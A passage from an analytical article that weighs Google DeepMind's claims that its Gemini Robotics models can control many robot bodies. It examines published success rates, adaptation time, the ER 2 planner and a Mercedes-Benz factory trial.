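| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Pack tools into kits | 78.9% |
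| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The three whole-body results are the most relevant to the claim that the model controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". The robot was much less successful at picking things up from the floor than from a shelf, probably because it has to crouch and keep its balance while it reaches. If each percentage is simply the share of runs that succeeded, DeepMind must have run at least 35 trials for the floor and 38 for the shelf. With that many trials, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 50.

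The success rate for unscrewing a bulb is 92%, while the other four tasks with SharpaWave hands average 38%. The socket holds a bulb in place while the fingers unscrew it, but a loose bulb must first be lined up with the thread. In the chart's caption, Google DeepMind calls success rates "medium to high" for whole-body and gripper tasks, but not for tasks with many-fingered hands.

One set of weights can therefore control quite different bodies, but not equally well. The July flagship model's results also don't show how well it would control an unfamiliar body. The training data for Gemini Robotics 1.5 already included Apollo and a pair of Franka arms, so the July model had very probably learned from both kinds of robot.

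Google DeepMind hasn't published a test in which the flagship model adapts to a new humanoid within hours. On-Device 2 can't provide that evidence, because the company puts whole-body control outside that model's scope. There is therefore no published figure for how long it would take to put the system on another make of humanoid.

### A separate copy for each robot

In the model card for On-Device 2, Google DeepMind makes the more modest claim that it trained the model to provide "a general base" for tasks on bi-arm robots. This is the idea of adapting a copy of one model to each robot. The learning curves for the SO101 and the Dexmate support this idea, since On-Device 2 was a much better base than its predecessor on both.

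According to the card, DeepMind introduced these robots "exclusively during post-training", which could mean one training run for each robot or a single run for both. Separate runs seem more likely. If there was a single run, it would have produced one set of weights that controls two new robots, and the July test would also be some evidence for shared weights.

Separate copies create work that shared weights would avoid. Suppose a company runs five kinds of robot, each with its own copy of the model. When DeepMind releases a better base model, the company has to adapt it to each kind of robot and test all five copies again before they can all benefit. It can reuse its old recordings, so the adaptation takes computing time rather than days of steering robots by hand. A skill that one kind of robot has learned since the last release also doesn't reach the other four unless someone adds recordings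 of that skill to their training data.

This is manageable if base models appear about once a year, as On-Device 1 and 2 did. But the flagship's successor came out after just over three months. At that pace, the company would have to either adapt and test 15 to 20 copies a year or skip some releases.

### One planner for robots with their own controllers

ER 2 can work with a robot that no DeepMind VLA has controlled. A developer declares the robot's existing commands as tools that ER 2 may call, and streams video, sound or text to the model. ER 2 chooses a command, follows the result on video and decides what to do next. Hansen and Xu say it can hand control of the robot's movements to "any given" VLA, but a tool can also be ordinary control software.

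They demonstrated this with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. ER 2 called Spot's own functions to navigate and move its manipulator, and the robot fetched a popcorn snack when asked. Spot is not a bi-arm robot, so ER 2 worked with a kind of body that DeepMind's claim of adaptation within hours does not cover.

ER 2 could direct Spot because Boston Dynamics' software already handled the harder part, keeping the robot upright and moving its joints. ER 2 only had to decide where to go and what to fetch. A shared planner would leave most of the problem unsolved for a new robot without a working controller.

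The controller's weaknesses also limit the planner. If the flagship ties a rubbish bag in 44% of runs, a planner that allows a second attempt might raise this to 69%, but it can't improve the robot's dexterity.

SiliconANGLE reports that ER 2 can split a long chore among several robots, and DeepMind showed it coordinating Apollo 2 with a Franka Duo. DeepMind had tested both robots with the same flagship checkpoint, so they may well have shared a VLA as well as a planner. If so, this demonstration came closer than any other in July to one system for different bodies, although neither body was new to the system.

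Hansen and Xu argue that robots should work in teams because no single robot suits every task, but they give no success rate for the teamwork or for Spot's errand. IT Brief UK points out that dividing the work improves efficiency only if the software handles communication and assigns tasks reliably. This includes timing, since one robot has to know when the other has finished. In a video test, ER 2 identified the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy, which is good for a single handover but would probably lead to some mistakes in a job with dozens of them.

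A planner is easier to share than a VLA partly because it is closer to an ordinary language model. Google DeepMind refers readers to the model card of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general models, for the known limitations of ER 2. Improvements in how well such models follow instructions or understand video could therefore benefit every robot that uses the planner, without new recordings.

### The case for a common model

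The scientific argument for a common model is that robots can learn from each other's data. When it released Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind argued that learning across robot bodies makes learning new skills faster. The potential saving is large. Suppose a company has five kinds of robot and wants each of them to do the same 20 tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task. Without any transfer, it needs

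5 × 20 × 200 = 20,000 demonstrations.

If skills carried over perfectly, it could record the 20 tasks on one robot and then 200 demonstrations on each of the other four to teach the model their bodies:

20 × 200 + 4 × 200 = 4,800 demonstrations.

At one minute per demonstration, including the time to put the objects back, the recording falls from 333 hours to 80.

DeepMind's July results don't establish that a new robot can skip demonstrations of tasks another robot has already learned, because the new robots evidently received demonstrations of the tasks in the test. The results do support the claim that a new robot needs fewer demonstrations for each task. In zero-shot tests, Gemini Robotics 1.5 did transfer skills between robots without further demonstrations, but only between robots the model had already been trained on.

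Cheaper integration is a more practical argument and has better evidence. A factory that switches to a different make of arm could keep its planner, its written instructions and its method of recording demonstrations, and replace only the adapted VLA. It would still have to redo much of the safety work for the new arm.

Robot makers without an AI team might gain the most. A company that builds good arms could sell them with a model that can already pick up a cup, instead of hiring people to train one. Trossen's advice on table colours suggests that at least one hardware maker already treats compatibility with other companies' models as a selling point.

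Google has a commercial interest in one model for every robot because it supplies the software and not the robots, as The Next Web notes. It can have more customers if its models can control more bodies. Its partners include Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. Aaron Saunders, formerly Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer, now works at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Nvidia are also building robot models.

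There is also a political reason to want models that can move between bodies. The Next Web reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and that many of the robots that might run Google's software come from China. A customer who has to replace a Chinese arm with another make would lose much less if the model needed only a few hours of demonstrations on the new arm.

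### The case against

A model that has to serve every robot may do a particular job less reliably than one built for that job. DeepMind's 2025 results give this worry some support. Under familiar conditions on a pair of Franka arms, the adapted Gemini Robotics model did only slightly better than small models trained from scratch for single tasks.

However, conditions in real workplaces change. In the same tests, the adapted model had a clearer lead when objects were moved or unfamiliar, which suggests that general training helps most when the job varies. A hospital or warehouse where the objects change every week therefore has more to gain from a general model than a factory that repeats one movement a million times a year, which can use a specialised model or an ordinary program.

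The objection is also weaker against adapted copies than against shared weights, because each adapted copy is a specialised model. A developer can train it on one robot and one task until it works, even if it can no longer control anything else.

Even with a general model, a second body also needs new safety checks and usually new demonstrations. Two hundred examples is still a lot by human standards. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, told reporters that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web.

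Any new robot needs tests and safety work, even one with a traditional program, so defenders of a common model can reasonably argue that the fair comparison is the total effort with and without the model. DeepMind hasn't published that comparison. Humanoid.Guide points out that the July release contained no independent test results or deployment counts, and asks whether Apollo 2's whole-body control would hold up outside curated demonstrations, at speeds useful in real work. Parada concedes that the robots need to move faster.

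Dependence on one supplier is a harder objection to answer. Google DeepMind decides who can use On-Device 2 and when to release the next version. A robot maker that builds its product around the model would have little bargaining power if Google raised the price or lost interest in robots.

A company's strongest protection against dependence on DeepMind would be its own recordings, which it can also use to train an openly released VLA such as π0.5 if DeepMind's terms allow it. The planner is easier to replace than the VLA because it communicates through text and tool calls. The company would still depend on its supplier, but if it kept its recordings in a common format, it could change supplier without starting again.

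### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026, DeepMind reported results from tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bulk containers and placed them in trays in the order needed on the line, a job known as kitting. An ER model followed the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) describes the same task and plants.

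The robots succeeded in 96% of tasks, much better than most of the flagship's results in July, and did so on a working production line rather than in a laboratory. This is a strong result for one job on one body, but the trial was a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took or how fast the line was running, so the robots may still be too slow to replace a person.

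The value of the 96% success rate also depends on what counted as one task. If a task was a single bracket, and failures were independent, a tray of 20 brackets would be entirely correct only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). If a task was a whole tray, only one tray in 25 would need correction. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, quotes a commenter who objected that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. At one task every 30 seconds, a 4% failure rate would mean almost five failures an hour. A person or a second check could catch them, but would add to the cost.

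The preparation time is more relevant to the July claim. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the model's performance rose considerably after only a few weeks of post-training and dropped very little when the robot moved to the real Mercedes line (宋子乔, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

A robot that DeepMind's models had controlled for well over a year needed weeks of further training for one factory job, whereas On-Device 2 took hours to learn robots it had never controlled. These figures are compatible because the training ended at different levels of performance, with On-Device 2's final success rates well below Apollo 2's 96%. A humanoid with many-fingered hands is also harder to control than two arms with grippers, and some of the weeks may have been spent arranging the work rather than training. Still, preparing a new robot for a production line will probably take closer to the weeks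 Cardenas reported than the hours DeepMind reported.

### Whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 adapts faster

DeepMind's laboratory tests of the new model included serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 智东西, the robots worked 20–30% faster than with an earlier baseline model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

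The July flagship used a dustpan successfully in 32% of runs with SharpaWave hands, so the 0% baseline in November must come from another model, another set-up or a different version of the task. The improvement over the July model could therefore be smaller than the gaps between these pairs of figures.

In July, Parada described human-level dexterity as something DeepMind was still working towards. Four months later, Google DeepMind's product page advertises that Gemini Robotics 2.5 "unlocks human-level dexterity". The figures don't support that claim, since getting the rubbish into the dustpan in only 52% of attempts would be a poor result for a person.

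According to the page, the model can control "any type of robot, from tabletop robots to full humanoids". The page gives no adaptation time, number of examples or list of robots that were new to the model. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026) lists learning speed among the model's intended improvements, but this could refer to new tasks on a familiar robot, and Parada doesn't mention it in her summary of the release. The July graphs for On-Device 2 are still the most specific evidence of how quickly one of DeepMind's models learns a new body.
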